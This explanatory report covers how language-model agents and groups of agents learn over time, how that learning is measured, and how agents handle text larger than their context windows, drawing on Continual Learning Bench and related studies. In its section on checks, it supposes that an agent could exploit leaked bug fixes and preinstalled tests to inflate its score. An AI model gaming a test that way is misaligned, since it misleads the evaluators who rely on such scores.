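# What groups of language model agents can demonstrably learn over time

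## What it would mean for a group of language model agents to keep learning

Continual learning is the ability of a system to improve through a sequence of experiences while keeping what it learned earlier. The benchmark paper *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) recounts how researchers found in 1989 that training a neural network on one thing after another could overwrite what it had learned first. Since 2023, researchers have also studied continual learning in language model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. These agents can save lessons in files and reuse them without changing the underlying model. Companies also run agents in groups, which raises the question of whether agents can learn from one another.

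### Models, agents and groups

A language model is a neural network that reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers that control how strongly one part of the network influences another. Training sets the weights, and they normally don't change after release. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, gives the example that a user's praise for a chatbot's work has no effect on its weights.

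The context window is the text that the model can attend to at one time. It holds the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents someone has added. Windows are large but finite. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, could hold roughly two million tokens, or about 25 novels by Transformer's estimate.

An agent is a language model that works in steps, calling a tool such as a search engine or a spreadsheet, reading the result and choosing the next step until the task is done. The model itself only produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to run the tools, return the results, supply the instructions and manage any saved files. The harness matters enough that *Continual Learning Exam* scores 17 pairs of harness and model rather than models alone.

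A multi-agent system is several agents, copies of one model or different models, that exchange messages, files or lessons. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, sells one. The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* describes a lead agent that hands out work to up to 20 specialised agents, each with its own instructions, tools and context window. All of them use the same file system. Because their context windows are separate, a fact that one agent reads reaches the others only through a message or a file.

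### Where a lesson can stay

Suppose a bakery uses an agent to enter its suppliers' invoices. One supplier, a flour mill, writes dates with the day first, so 04/07 means 4 July. The agent enters 7 April, and the bookkeeper corrects it. That correction might end up in the agent's context, an external memory, or the model's weights.

If nobody does anything more, the correction stays in the context window, and the agent reads the mill's dates properly for the rest of the session. Researchers call this in-context learning, meaning that text in the window changes the agent's behaviour without changing its weights. The correction takes effect at once, takes almost no effort to write, and keeps the bookkeeper's exact words available. But the window has limited space, and it works less well as it fills. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) reports that performance can drop sharply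 depending on how long the text is and where the relevant passage appears in it. In a long session, the harness may use compaction, which replaces older material with a summary to free space. *Agent memory*, an overview from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), warns that the summary loses detail, which could include a single remark about date formats. In any case, the window starts empty on Monday, so the agent enters 7 April again.

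The agent could instead write a line in a file about suppliers: "The mill puts the day first." That file is external memory, a store that an agent writes and can read in a later session. On Monday the agent opens the file, the line enters the new context window, and the agent gets the date right. The store can grow without any change to the model, and people can inspect it. According to *Using agent memory*, developers on Anthropic's platform can read and edit each memory directly, and every change saves a version they can go back to.

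The problems with external memory arise mostly at reading time. A note has no effect until it is in the context window, and a harness cannot load everything. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, automatically loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, according to 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's memory research. The opening lines serve as an index to the rest. If the bakery's file grows to thousands of lines, the line about the mill may still be there but never come up in a search. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* calls this "functional forgetting." A note can also go out of date. If the mill changes its accounting software and starts putting the month first, the old note will cause an agent that relies on it to get every date wrong.

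Finally, the bakery's software firm could train the model further on a few thousand corrected invoices, which would put the lesson in the weights. The model would then read the mill's dates correctly without having to find a note or using tokens to read it. It might even cope with a new supplier that uses the same format. However, someone has to prepare the examples and pay for the training, and the effects are hard to confine. The model might begin to read other suppliers' dates with the day first, or get worse at something unrelated. Removing the lesson is harder still. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) states that "parametric memory has no tombstone", meaning that the weights contain no separate entry for the lesson that could be deleted like a row in a database.

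Some taxonomies add a fourth place where an agent can keep what it learns. A harness can save the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, and load them again later. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* counts these activations as a separate kind of memory, tied to one model and difficult for people to inspect. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026) groups them with the weights as "internal memory" but notes that, unlike weights, they do not last. Most arguments about whether agents learn concern the other three places, which are the context, the external store and the weights.

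Where a correction is stored matters more once there are several agents. A correction in one agent's context helps only that agent, but a shared file can help or mislead every agent with access to it. For this reason, the platform in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* lets developers make a shared store read-only for some agents, and logs which agent and session each memory came from. New weights reach every agent that runs the retrained model, including agents at another bakery where the correction would be wrong because the mill puts the month first in dates.

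### Definitions, and a quarrel over one of them

*Continual Learning Exam* has a compact way of writing all this down. Let θ stand for the model's weights, s for whatever the harness keeps outside them (notes, skills, other saved information), and e for the experience available at a given stage, including any feedback. A learning step is then

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

where U is the procedure, whatever it may be, that turns experience into an update. Retraining changes θ. An agent with a frozen model changes only s, so its update comes out as (θₙ, sₙ₊₁). The bookkeeper's correction is part of e, and the line in the suppliers' file is a change to s. An update of either kind counts as continual learning only if it aims to improve later work while preserving useful abilities that the system already had.

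Forgetting is a drop in performance on earlier tasks caused by learning later ones. When the drop is severe, it is called catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the classical problem as one in which tasks arrive in order. At task k, the model has to fit the new data while keeping its total expected error over tasks 1 to k low, even though the data for tasks 1 to k − 1 is mostly unavailable. This requires two properties that conflict. Plasticity is how fast a system takes in new information, and stability is how well it keeps and reuses the old. A model that learns the mill's format from a few examples but then starts garbling the dairy's dates is plastic but not stable.

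External memory reduces this conflict but does not remove it. Adding a line to a file leaves the old lines intact, whereas new training may damage old skills. The conflict recurs when notes contradict each other, searches miss notes, or cleanup deletes the wrong ones.

People disagree about whether the line in the file counts as learning. Transformer argues that learning, at its core, means updating a model's weights, and that a deployed model "can't actually learn from its mistakes". It compares such a model to Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to rely on notes and clues tattooed on his body. The distinction matters because a lesson in the weights affects the model whenever it runs and may carry over to cases unlike the one that taught it, while a lesson in a file helps only if the agent finds the file and the model makes good use of what it reads.

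Classical research also uses the narrow sense. Hou and colleagues identify three assumptions that it rarely stated: learning happens in a training stage before release, the weights store the result, and gradient-based optimisation (many small adjustments to the weights, each of which reduces error) produces it. They regard all three as design choices of the setting in which the field developed, rather than as part of the goal of continual learning.

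Those who accept external memory as a form of learning look at what the system does afterwards. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues that a system can learn new things and retain old ones without constant changes to its weights, and that a memory should be judged by whether it improves later actions, not just by whether stored facts can be recalled. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent, Eko, that gets no tasks, demonstrations or rewards from outside and writes its own notes as it explores an environment. When a technique is deleted from the notes, Eko loses the corresponding skill, which shows that the skill depended on the note. A defender of the narrow usage can take the same result as evidence that the skill never belonged to the model.

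Both sides agree about what happens inside these systems but disagree about what counts as the learner. If the learner is the model, an agent with frozen weights does not learn, however good its notes become. If the learner is the whole system of model, harness and files, it learns whenever its saved experience improves later work. The wider usage is more sensible for judging agents, since people use the whole system, but it can mislead unless the claim also says where the knowledge is stored. For example, "the agent learned the mill's format" leaves open whether the knowledge would survive the loss of a file. Learning in the weights and learning outside them can also be combined. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of modular memory, proposes using both in-context and in-weight learning, and giving the core model a separate long-term memory for fast adaptation.

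"Memory" has a similar problem, because two teams can each report that memory improved their agent and mean different things by it. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) uses "agent memory" for knowledge that Claude gains from experience, such as its dealings with users and its assigned tasks, and keeps between sessions. The definition leaves out changes to the weights, in-context learning and compaction, so the line in the suppliers' file counts as memory but the correction in the chat, the summary of a long session and the retrained model do not. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* also counts the context window and adaptable weights as memory.

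### Reading a lot, running for long, and learning from others

People often conflate three abilities when they make claims about groups of agents: taking in a large body of text, operating for a long time, and improving through contact with other agents. Having one of these abilities does not imply having either of the others.

An agent given several years of invoices in its context window may correctly identify within minutes the month in which flour cost the most. It has processed a lot of text, but it ran only briefly, worked without other agents, and retains nothing after the session closes.

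An agent that enters invoices one at a time for a month, with the harness compacting the session whenever the context window fills up, is an example of long operation. It works alone, never has much text in its context, and may misread the mill's dates on the last day exactly as it did on the first. *Continual Learning Exam* makes the general point that keeping an agent's files and applications from task to task lets the work continue, but does not establish that the agent is becoming more capable.

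Suppose instead that one agent enters a single invoice, and another checks the entry and sends back one sentence about the date format. The agent that made the error saves the sentence and gets the next invoice right. It has improved through contact with another agent after reading one page and running for a few minutes. But the bookkeeper could have sent the same sentence, or the agent could have found the same information in a printed list of suppliers' date formats. The example shows that an agent can use a lesson from another agent, but not that the lesson had to come from one.

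### What to ask of a demonstration

Five questions will sort out most claims that a system of this kind has learned.

- What changed? The answer should be something about the work. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, suggests tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in as familiar tasks come back. A growing folder of notes is no evidence by itself.

- Where is the change? Start a fresh session, or delete the notes, and see whether the improvement goes away. If it survives both, and the harness is the same as before, the weights are the place to look.

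- What did the testers compare it with? An agent can solve 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them, as Lorica points out, so a high score settles nothing. He recommends an identical copy whose memory the tester wipes between tasks. Other comparisons answer other questions. In *Continual Learning Exam*, feedback on a failed submission and a chance to revise it raised the share of completed work by a median of 5.3 percentage points. That is the value of feedback plus a second attempt, which is not the same as the value of experience from earlier tasks.

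- Did it last? An improvement within one session may be in-context learning and no more. The harder test comes in later sessions, after the system has learned other things, and after some of what it learned has stopped being true.

- Were the other agents needed? Ten agents make more attempts and read more text than one, so a group can come out ahead simply because it spent more. The fair opponent is a single agent with the same number of tokens or the same budget, and with access to the same notes.

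## How to measure whether an agent has learned

A high score does not show that the bakery's agent has learned, since the model may have been that good from the start. A rising score is better evidence, but still weak. The agent may do better in March than in January because the March invoices had simpler layouts, or because the software firm switched to a stronger model in February. A flat score can also mislead, since an agent that is learning may score the same if its work keeps getting harder.

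In *Beyond Static Intelligence*, a talk on evaluating continual learning, Asawa (2026) compares two imaginary systems. One improves during the run. The other starts at a higher level and collects more total reward, although nothing shows that it benefited from its earlier tasks. Asawa also warns against building a test from a sequence of unrelated problems. For example, solving one question from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't necessarily help with the next.

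### Running the system with and without its past

To test whether an agent has learned, Lorica recommends comparing it with a copy whose memory has been wiped. The tester runs the same system twice on the same tasks. In the stateful run, the system keeps whatever its experience has left behind, such as conversation history, notes or updated weights. In the stateless run, the tester restores the original state before every task. Both runs start with the same model and use the same harness, tools and instructions, so each task is equally hard in both.

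Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call the difference between the two runs the gain. For task number t,

gain(t) = stateful reward(t) − stateless reward(t)

where the reward is the task's own score and higher is better. The gain on the fifth task is what the first four were worth to it. A negative gain means that the system would have done better with its memory wiped.

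Raw gains are hard to compare, because a system that already does well has less room to improve. Normalised gain divides by that room, which Asawa and colleagues call headroom:

normalised gain = (stateful − stateless) / (maximum − stateless)

Here each term is an average over all the tasks in the run. Suppose the maximum score is 1 and keeping its memory raises one system's score from 0.40 to 0.55. It has gained 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25% of its headroom. Another system goes from 0.80 to 0.84, a gain of 0.04 out of a possible 0.20, or 20%. The second system is the better one to use today, although the first has learned a larger share of what it had left to learn.

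Asawa and colleagues also use a normalised reward to rank systems by how well they do the work. The formula is the same as for normalised gain, except that a fixed reference, the stateless score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, replaces the system's own stateless score. A weak system that learns a lot can therefore have a high normalised gain and a normalised reward near zero.

### Transfer between tasks

Gain lumps all earlier experience together. When the experience falls into distinct tasks, it also helps to know in which direction the benefit or damage runs. Write s(i | 1…j) for the score on task i after the system has learned tasks 1 to j. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier tasks on one that the system has not yet learned:

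forward transfer to task i = s(i | 1…i−1) − s(i | no earlier tasks)

Backward transfer is the effect of later tasks on one that it has already learned. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LifeMem*, express it as a proportion of the earlier score:

backward transfer on task i = [s(i | 1…N) − s(i | 1…i)] / s(i | 1…i)

where N is the number of tasks. They average this over every task but the last. A negative value is forgetting.

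Say the bakery's agent learns the mill's invoices and then the dairy's. A new agent gets 40% of the dairy's invoices right, while one that has learned only the mill's gets 50%, so forward transfer is 10 percentage points. The agent's accuracy on the mill's invoices falls from 80% before it learns the dairy's to 60% afterwards, so backward transfer is −0.20 / 0.80, or −25%.

Memory can raise an agent's overall score even if the agent gets worse at tasks it learned earlier. Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, on tasks from ten environments that included web shopping and household robots. With Synapse, a method that retrieves records of similar past tasks, the agent averaged 39.2 at the end, against 28.8 without memory. But its backward transfer, the change in performance on earlier tasks after learning later ones, was −7.0%. With the researchers' own method, LifeMem,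 which groups past records by workflow, the agent averaged 44.1 and had a backward transfer of +5.7%.

### Continual Learning Bench

The fullest published use of the stateless comparison is Continual Learning Bench, which researchers at UC Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the data company Snorkel AI released in June 2026. It has 301 problems in six domains. The problems in each domain share a structure that an agent can discover only by working on them.

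| Task | Problems | What an agent can discover | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase adaptation | 19 | Layout and test commands of two Python projects | Fixing each bug in few steps |
| Database exploration | 40 | Table names, units and quirks of the data | Correct answers with few queries |
| Cohort studies | 20 | How five biased medical studies fit together | Accurate survival estimates for 36 patient groups |
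| Blind spectrum monitoring | 90 | Radio transmitters, including silent ones | Overlap between the reported and true occupied frequencies |
| Exploitable poker | 120 | Fixed habits of three opponents | Profit per hand |
| Sales prediction | 12 | Growth rates and price effects across three shops | Low forecasting error |

Asawa and colleagues admit a task only if it meets three conditions. A new system must start well below the maximum score, the problems must share structure that training is unlikely to have supplied, and the feedback must make it possible to work out that structure. This is why the disease in the medical studies is fictional and the poker opponents follow set rules. Two authors review each proposal, and then two or three specialists in the field judge whether it is realistic, whether knowledge from early problems is reusable, and whether performance should measurably improve.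 The specialists spent an average of 2.14 hours on each round of review.

The specialists judged that people could learn these tasks, but did not measure how much people would learn. This matters most for the cohort studies, where the best system made almost no progress. Without human scores, it is hard to tell whether the system is a weak learner or the tasks give it too little to learn from.

### Forty questions about one database

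In the database task, the agent answers 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews and has to find out for itself how the database works. The designers shortened the column names to codes and stored prices in whole cents for electronics but in dollars for the other two product groups. They also removed a table from some groups, so a query that works for one group may fail on another.

The agent may send up to 15 exploratory queries before each answer. A correct answer earns

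reward = 1 − (queries used / 15)

and a wrong one earns nothing. One question asks how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that remembers that "g2_reviews" is the electronics review table and "vrf" the column for verified purchases needs one query and earns 0.93. An agent starting afresh might need three, which would earn it 0.80.

After question 20, the designers change the database. They add a column of updated electronics prices but leave the old one in place, so a query that used to be right still runs but returns outdated prices. They split the review dates for musical instruments into separate year and month columns and delete 30% of the original values. They also rename one table, remove some of its rows, and add a replacement table. An agent has to notice these changes while keeping what is still true, such as the meaning of most column codes.

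Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed best on this task. It earned 22.05 points out of 40 with its history and 8.20 without it. The gain is 13.85 points out of a possible 31.80, or 43.6%.

### The published results

Asawa and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and memory. The simplest memory method, plain in-context learning, keeps the whole history in the context window and drops material only when the window is full. In the notepad version, the model keeps its own notes. Mem0 extracts facts automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant ones at each step. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after every problem. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, condense their history as it grows.

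All the systems except Codex went through each task five times, usually with the problems reshuffled within each stage. The ± figures are 95% confidence intervals, and the cost is for one pass through all six tasks.

| System | Model | Normalised reward (%) | Normalised gain (%) | Cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain in-context learning | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 ± 4.1 | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 30.4 |
| Plain in-context learning | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.4 |
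| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0 ± 7.1 | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 38.6 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 ± 6.4 | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 18.3 |
| Plain in-context learning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2 ± 4.4 | 19.5 ± 4.1 | 49.6 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 ± 3.3 | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 14.3 |
| Plain in-context learning | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0 ± 4.7 | 16.4 ± 3.8 | 7.6 |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 6.6 | 14.6 | 27.2 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 ± 2.7 | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 62.8 |
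| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 ± 5.7 | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 31.5 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 ± 3.4 | 9.4 ± 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Plain in-context learning | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 ± 4.1 | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 15.2 |

In Asawa and colleagues' results, none of the dedicated memory systems clearly beat plain in-context learning, and some did much worse at a higher price. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that plain in-context learning outperforms such systems. ACE cost the most and gained 8.6%. It ran only on GPT-5.4, so its gain should be compared with the 20.1% that plain in-context learning gained on that model, not with the 25.4% on Sonnet. Mem0 also ran only on GPT-5.4, where it matched plain in-context learning in both gain and cost. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than plain in-context learning with the full history.

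The average also hides large differences between tasks. Dividing the top system's published gain on each task by its headroom gives 71% in sales prediction, 25% in the database task, 24% in spectrum monitoring, 23% in the codebase task, 7% in the cohort studies and 3% in poker. Sales prediction, with only 12 problems, accounts for nearly half of the 25.4% average, which would be about 16% without it.

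### Adapting to change and carrying knowledge over

Most of the tasks pass through stages, such as a new poker opponent or a new medical study. Asawa and colleagues use the stages to split normalised gain into two parts. The stability part comes from the first problem of each stage, where the agent has only earlier stages to draw on. The plasticity part comes from all the remaining problems, where it has already had some feedback on the new conditions. In symbols, for either set of problems S,

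part(S) = share of problems in S × (stateful − stateless, averaged over S) / (maximum − stateless, averaged over the run)

and the two parts add up to the normalised gain. The notepad with Sonnet 4.6 had the largest stability part. Plain in-context learning and Claude Code generally owed more to plasticity. ACE, and plain in-context learning on GPT-5.4, showed almost no stability, so nearly all of their benefit came from repeated practice within a stage.

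The stability figures in Continual Learning Bench are based on few problems. Poker has five stages, so only five of its 120 hands count toward stability, and the agent has no experience on the first of those. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines stability differently, as the average change in scores on earlier tasks after the latest update, which is a form of backward transfer. By that measure, a method that keeps rewriting a single prompt lost 11.8 points on two earlier tasks while gaining 4.6 on a third. Stability in Continual Learning Bench is closer to forward transfer, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

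Logs from the benchmark show how agents go wrong. In the sales task, one agent scored 0.945 and concluded that it had forecast too many king-size beds for New York. It cut the forecast to about 228 every year. Its score fell to 0.936, so it then forecast a rise from 321 beds to 580 over five years. It never used the two results to choose a forecast in between.

Another agent had notes from 14 medical studies when it started the fifteenth. It ignored the definitions of 28 patient groups because it decided they came from "a different study schema", although it had seen the relevant variables in earlier studies. It gave all 28 groups the same survival figures and scored 0.005, while the best possible average is 0.162. Asawa and colleagues also saw agents form a wrong belief about the database early on and keep it after feedback that their answers were wrong.

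Retaining experience can make an agent perform worse. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad won 115 big blinds (the larger of poker's two forced bets) over the 120 hands when it kept its notes, compared with 317 when its notes were wiped before every hand.

*Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (Huang and Ma, 2026) measured how common harmful statements are in agents' memories. Huang and Ma froze the memories that four systems had built partway through three of the benchmark's tasks, deleted one statement at a time, and compared scores on later problems with and without it. They counted a statement as harmful if the whole 95% confidence interval for its effect was below zero. Between 12% and 33% of the statements were harmful, depending on the system and task, whereas chance alone would flag about 2.5% of statements that had no effect. Some of the harmful statements relied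 on information that the agent would not have later, and others were out of date or did not fit the later problems.

### The leaderboard and later models

In late 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still listed only the original 12 systems. Most of its averages are within three percentage points of those in the paper, but three are much higher. Normalised reward is 13.2% rather than 3.5% for the notepad with Sonnet 4.6, and 18.3% rather than 10.2% for plain in-context learning with Opus 4.7. The notepad with GPT-5.4 has a normalised gain of 15.6%, twice the 7.8% in the paper. Plain in-context learning with Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Code with the same model tie for the highest gain at 24.1%, and ACE has 7.7%. Scores for newer models come from other groups, which changed the test in ways that rule out a direct comparison. (Anthropic's runs on the database task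 belong with the later section on what agents keep.)

The largest of these tests is in *Routed Continual Learning* (Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta. The researchers shuffled the six tasks together with 97 banking enquiries, so that a poker hand might follow a database question. They compared three ways of keeping experience. The first kept a single history for everything. In the second, a language model read each new problem and chose which of several separate histories to attach. In the third, that model could also choose among five kinds of memory, including statistical models for numerical data. The table gives normalised gain over the same model with no memory, averaged over five runs.

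| Model | One shared history (%) | Separate histories (%) | Separate histories and a choice of memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.3 | 30.7 | 38.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.9 | 19.3 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.9 | 22.9 | 26.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.8 | 15.9 | 20.7 |

Plain in-context learning, which topped the original leaderboard, gained almost nothing once the tasks were mixed. Part of the reason may be that the shared history could hold only 100,000 tokens in total, while each separate history could hold 100,000, so the shared one had to drop old material sooner. Even so, the result shows that some of the method's earlier success depended on handling one task at a time.

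Huang and Ma kept the tasks separate and tried four models. For GPT-5.4, their scores for plain in-context learning, Mem0 and ACE match the previously published ones to three decimal places on five of the six tasks. Independent runs would be unlikely to match so closely, so Huang and Ma probably reused the earlier data, in which case these scores do not confirm it. Their results for two other models are new. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, plain in-context learning gained 17.6%, Mem0 12.9% and ACE 7.1%, which is much the same order as before. On MiniMax-M3, ACE gained the most at 15.9%, followed by plain in-context learning at 14.7% and Mem0 at 13.2%. How much a memory system helps evidently depends on the model that uses it.

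Huang and Ma's system, RIKA, gained between 20.1% and 23.9% on all four models. It adds a general rule to memory only after several later observations have supported it. Liu and colleagues' method keeps a set of prompts and adds a new one when an update would damage an existing one. They report that it averaged 36.3 on the six tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, against 22.2 for plain in-context learning. Both teams were testing their own methods, but together with the Meta study, their results make it unlikely that a plain history is the best that current models can do.

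The original test covers only six domains, its sequences are much shorter than many real deployments, and none of the tested systems updates its weights. Its designers acknowledge these limits. Asawa says the sequences may have been too short to expose the weaknesses of plain in-context learning, which he does not regard as the eventual solution.

### Checks for any test of learning

Measuring learning starts with the headroom, the gap between the stateless score and the maximum. If a copy of the agent with its memory wiped already scores 0.98 out of 1, an improvement of 0.01 counts as half the headroom, though one lucky answer could produce it. An unreachable maximum has the opposite effect and makes learning look smaller than it is. In the database task, full marks require 40 correct answers without a single query. Even an agent that had memorized every table would have to query the database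 to count anything, and at one query per question it would score at most 0.93.

A test should also vary the order of the tasks, because Qiu and colleagues found that order affected how much their agents learned. The stateless run removes the effect of easy tasks coming late, but it cannot show whether the agent improved because a helpful task happened to come early. Several runs with the tasks shuffled can show this. If the agent will do mixed work, the test should include mixed sequences.

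Noise affects both runs, so testers should repeat both. Asawa and colleagues ran each stateless baseline only once, reasoning that order cannot matter to a system with no memory. But a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, and their intervals omit that variation. It might be large in poker, where GPT-5.4's stateless winnings were 81 big blinds with the notepad, 90 with Mem0, 134 with plain in-context learning and 142 with ACE. Because the memory was wiped in every case, one would expect similar results. Differences between the harnesses may explain some of the spread, but with a single run of each, testers cannot tell how much is luck. The Meta study repeated its stateless runs five times.

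Evaluations should report cost separately, because an agent can save effort in one place by spending more in another. Bajaj (2026), in *Measure Learning at Steady State*, gave GPT-5.6 Luna 174 questions about one Formula 1 database. Over the last 40 questions, an agent with its full history used 0.95 queries per question, while fresh copies used between 4.6 and 5.6. It answered 74 of the 174 questions correctly, compared with 65 to 67 for the fresh copies. But its history grew from about 4,000 tokens to 95,000, and its run cost $9.92, compared with about $4.50 for the fresh copies. Compacting the history kept it near 26,000 tokens but raised the cost to $12.73. Bajaj ran the agent with the full history only once, so the small difference in accuracy is uncertain, but the differences in queries and cost are large. For the same reason, evaluations of several agents sharing the work should include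 an equal-compute comparison, in which a single agent gets the group's whole budget.

The final check is for contamination, meaning any route to the answers other than the learning under test. If a model saw the answers in training, both runs improve and the headroom shrinks. Leaks inside the test can be harder to interpret. Philip and colleagues found two in the released version of the codebase task. Later bug fixes remained in the project's version history, where an agent could read them, and the official tests were installed before the agent started work. Nobody has established whether any agent used these leaks. An agent that found the fixes on its first bug and remembered where to look would show a large gain without having learned much about the code. In the sales task, which contributed most to the winning average, files that an agent saved for one forecast were still there for the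 next, as the designers intended. An agent listed under plain in-context learning could therefore have relied on saved programs as well as its context.

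## Reading a body of text larger than the context window

The agents in Continual Learning Bench had to discover what they needed by doing the work. Often the knowledge is already written down, but there is too much of it to read at once. In November 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on the internal documents of Stainless, a software company it had bought in May. The documents comprise about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens, according to 机器之心. A model with a context window of two million tokens would have to fill it 210 times to read them all.

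When a body of text is larger than its context window, an agent can load as much of the text as fits, or search for passages when it needs them. It can also divide the reading among other agents, write a program that passes pieces of the text to copies of the model, or prepare a reference work in advance. The best method depends largely on the question.

### Finding, combining and forming an overall view

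Suppose the bakery has 5,000 old invoices. If the owner asks what the mill charged on 4 July, the answer is on one page, however large the archive is. If she asks how much the bakery spent on each kind of flour, the agent needs nearly every invoice, so the work grows in proportion to the number of invoices. If she asks which deliveries a supplier billed twice, the agent may have to compare every pair of invoices. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n invoices, or about 12.5 million here.

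She might also ask why costs keep rising, and which supplier's loss would hurt the bakery most. No single invoice contains either answer, and adding up invoices won't produce one unless the agent first understands the business as a whole well enough to work out which facts matter.

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) argues that how much text a model can handle well depends on the task. Its tests differ in how quickly the amount of necessary reading grows with the length of the text.

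| Test | Length of text (tokens) | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | About 8,000 to 1 million | One phrase or number in a mass of unrelated text |
| CodeQA | 23,000 to 4.2 million | A fixed number of files from a software project |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 6 to 11 million | Several documents out of 1,000 |
| OOLONG | 131,000 | A label for nearly every entry in a long list |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 32,000 | A comparison of nearly all pairs of entries |

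S-NIAH tests finding, and the other four test combining. None of the five calls for an overall view.

### Putting the whole text in the context

The simplest method is to paste in the whole text and add the question. The model can then relate any passage to any other, and there is no search step that could miss the right page. This is a sensible choice for a few dozen documents.

Reading a large archive in full is too expensive, even if a context window could hold it. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, a recent Anthropic model. At that rate, reading the Stainless files once would cost $3,360, and reading them separately for each of 25 questions would cost $84,000.

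Text that fits in the window can still defeat the model. Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5, which accepts up to 272,000 tokens. On S-NIAH it scored close to 100%, according to *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a later reproduction of their work. On OOLONG, with 131,000 tokens of text, it got 44% right. On OOLONG-Pairs it scored 0.1 out of 100, although the text took up less than an eighth of the window. (The score there is F1, which is high only if the model lists most of the correct pairs and few wrong ones.)

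The length at which accuracy falls therefore depends on the task. GPT-5 could find one sentence in a text several times longer than a text whose entries it failed to compare. GPT-5 is now an old model, and its successors may score much higher. The order of difficulty is more likely to stay the same, because some tasks require more work than others whatever model does them.

This failure is hard to see because the model returns a neat total whether or not it included every entry. One way to detect it is to start with a short extract whose answer a person has worked out, add entries in stages, and note the length at which the totals go wrong.

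When the text does not fit in the context window, the harness can use compaction, though this loses detail. Zhang and colleagues also tested this method. With compaction, GPT-5 answered 70.5% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, which it could not attempt by reading the documents directly, but it still scored 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs.

### Searching for passages

Retrieval keeps the archive outside the model and brings in only the passages that seem relevant. Cloudflare's *How Agent Memory works* describes a commercial service that searches stored conversations much as it would search documents. A model turns the question into keywords, topics and a vector (a list of numbers that represents the question's meaning). The service searches for all of these at once, and also searches the original messages in case the facts it extracted from them left something out. It then ranks the results, and a model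 writes an answer from the best ones.

An agent can repeat this loop several times. For instance, if a contract mentions a subsidiary that the question did not, the agent can then search for that subsidiary. This makes retrieval useful for combining a few documents as well as for finding one. GPT-5 with a keyword search tool answered 51% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions, at an average cost of $0.71 per question. Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, answered 12.7%. Both models used the same search method, so the difference must come from what they searched for and what they did with the results.

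Retrieval typically goes wrong when the search misses a document. For example, a search for "rye" may miss an invoice that lists "dark flour". Cloudflare's service returns an empty answer when nothing matches, which should prevent some made-up answers. This doesn't help when a search finds only three of four relevant contracts, because an answer based on three can look complete.

An advantage of BrowseComp-Plus is that the documents containing the evidence are known, so a tester can check whether the agent ever saw them and distinguish a bad search from bad reasoning. To run the same check on its own archive, a company needs some questions for which a person has already found every relevant document.

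Search is a poor way to compute a total. On OOLONG, GPT-5 scored 38% with the search tool, compared with 44% when it read the list directly. Nearly every entry affects the answer, so selecting only the most relevant ones loses information.

### Dividing the reading among sub-agents

Anthropic built a well-known system of this kind in 2025 for its Research feature. *Anthropic Context Engineering*, a third-party summary of the company's engineering posts, describes how it worked. A lead agent studied the question, made a plan and saved it to a file so that it wouldn't be lost when the harness cut off context beyond 200,000 tokens. The lead agent then started several sub-agents, each with its own context window and part of the question. A sub-agent might use tens of thousands of tokens, but it sent back a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Another agent added the citations at the end.

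The sub-agents can work at the same time, and useless pages stay out of the lead agent's context. But a sub-agent that summarizes 50,000 tokens in 1,500 leaves out 97% of the text, and it has to choose what to keep without seeing what the others have found.

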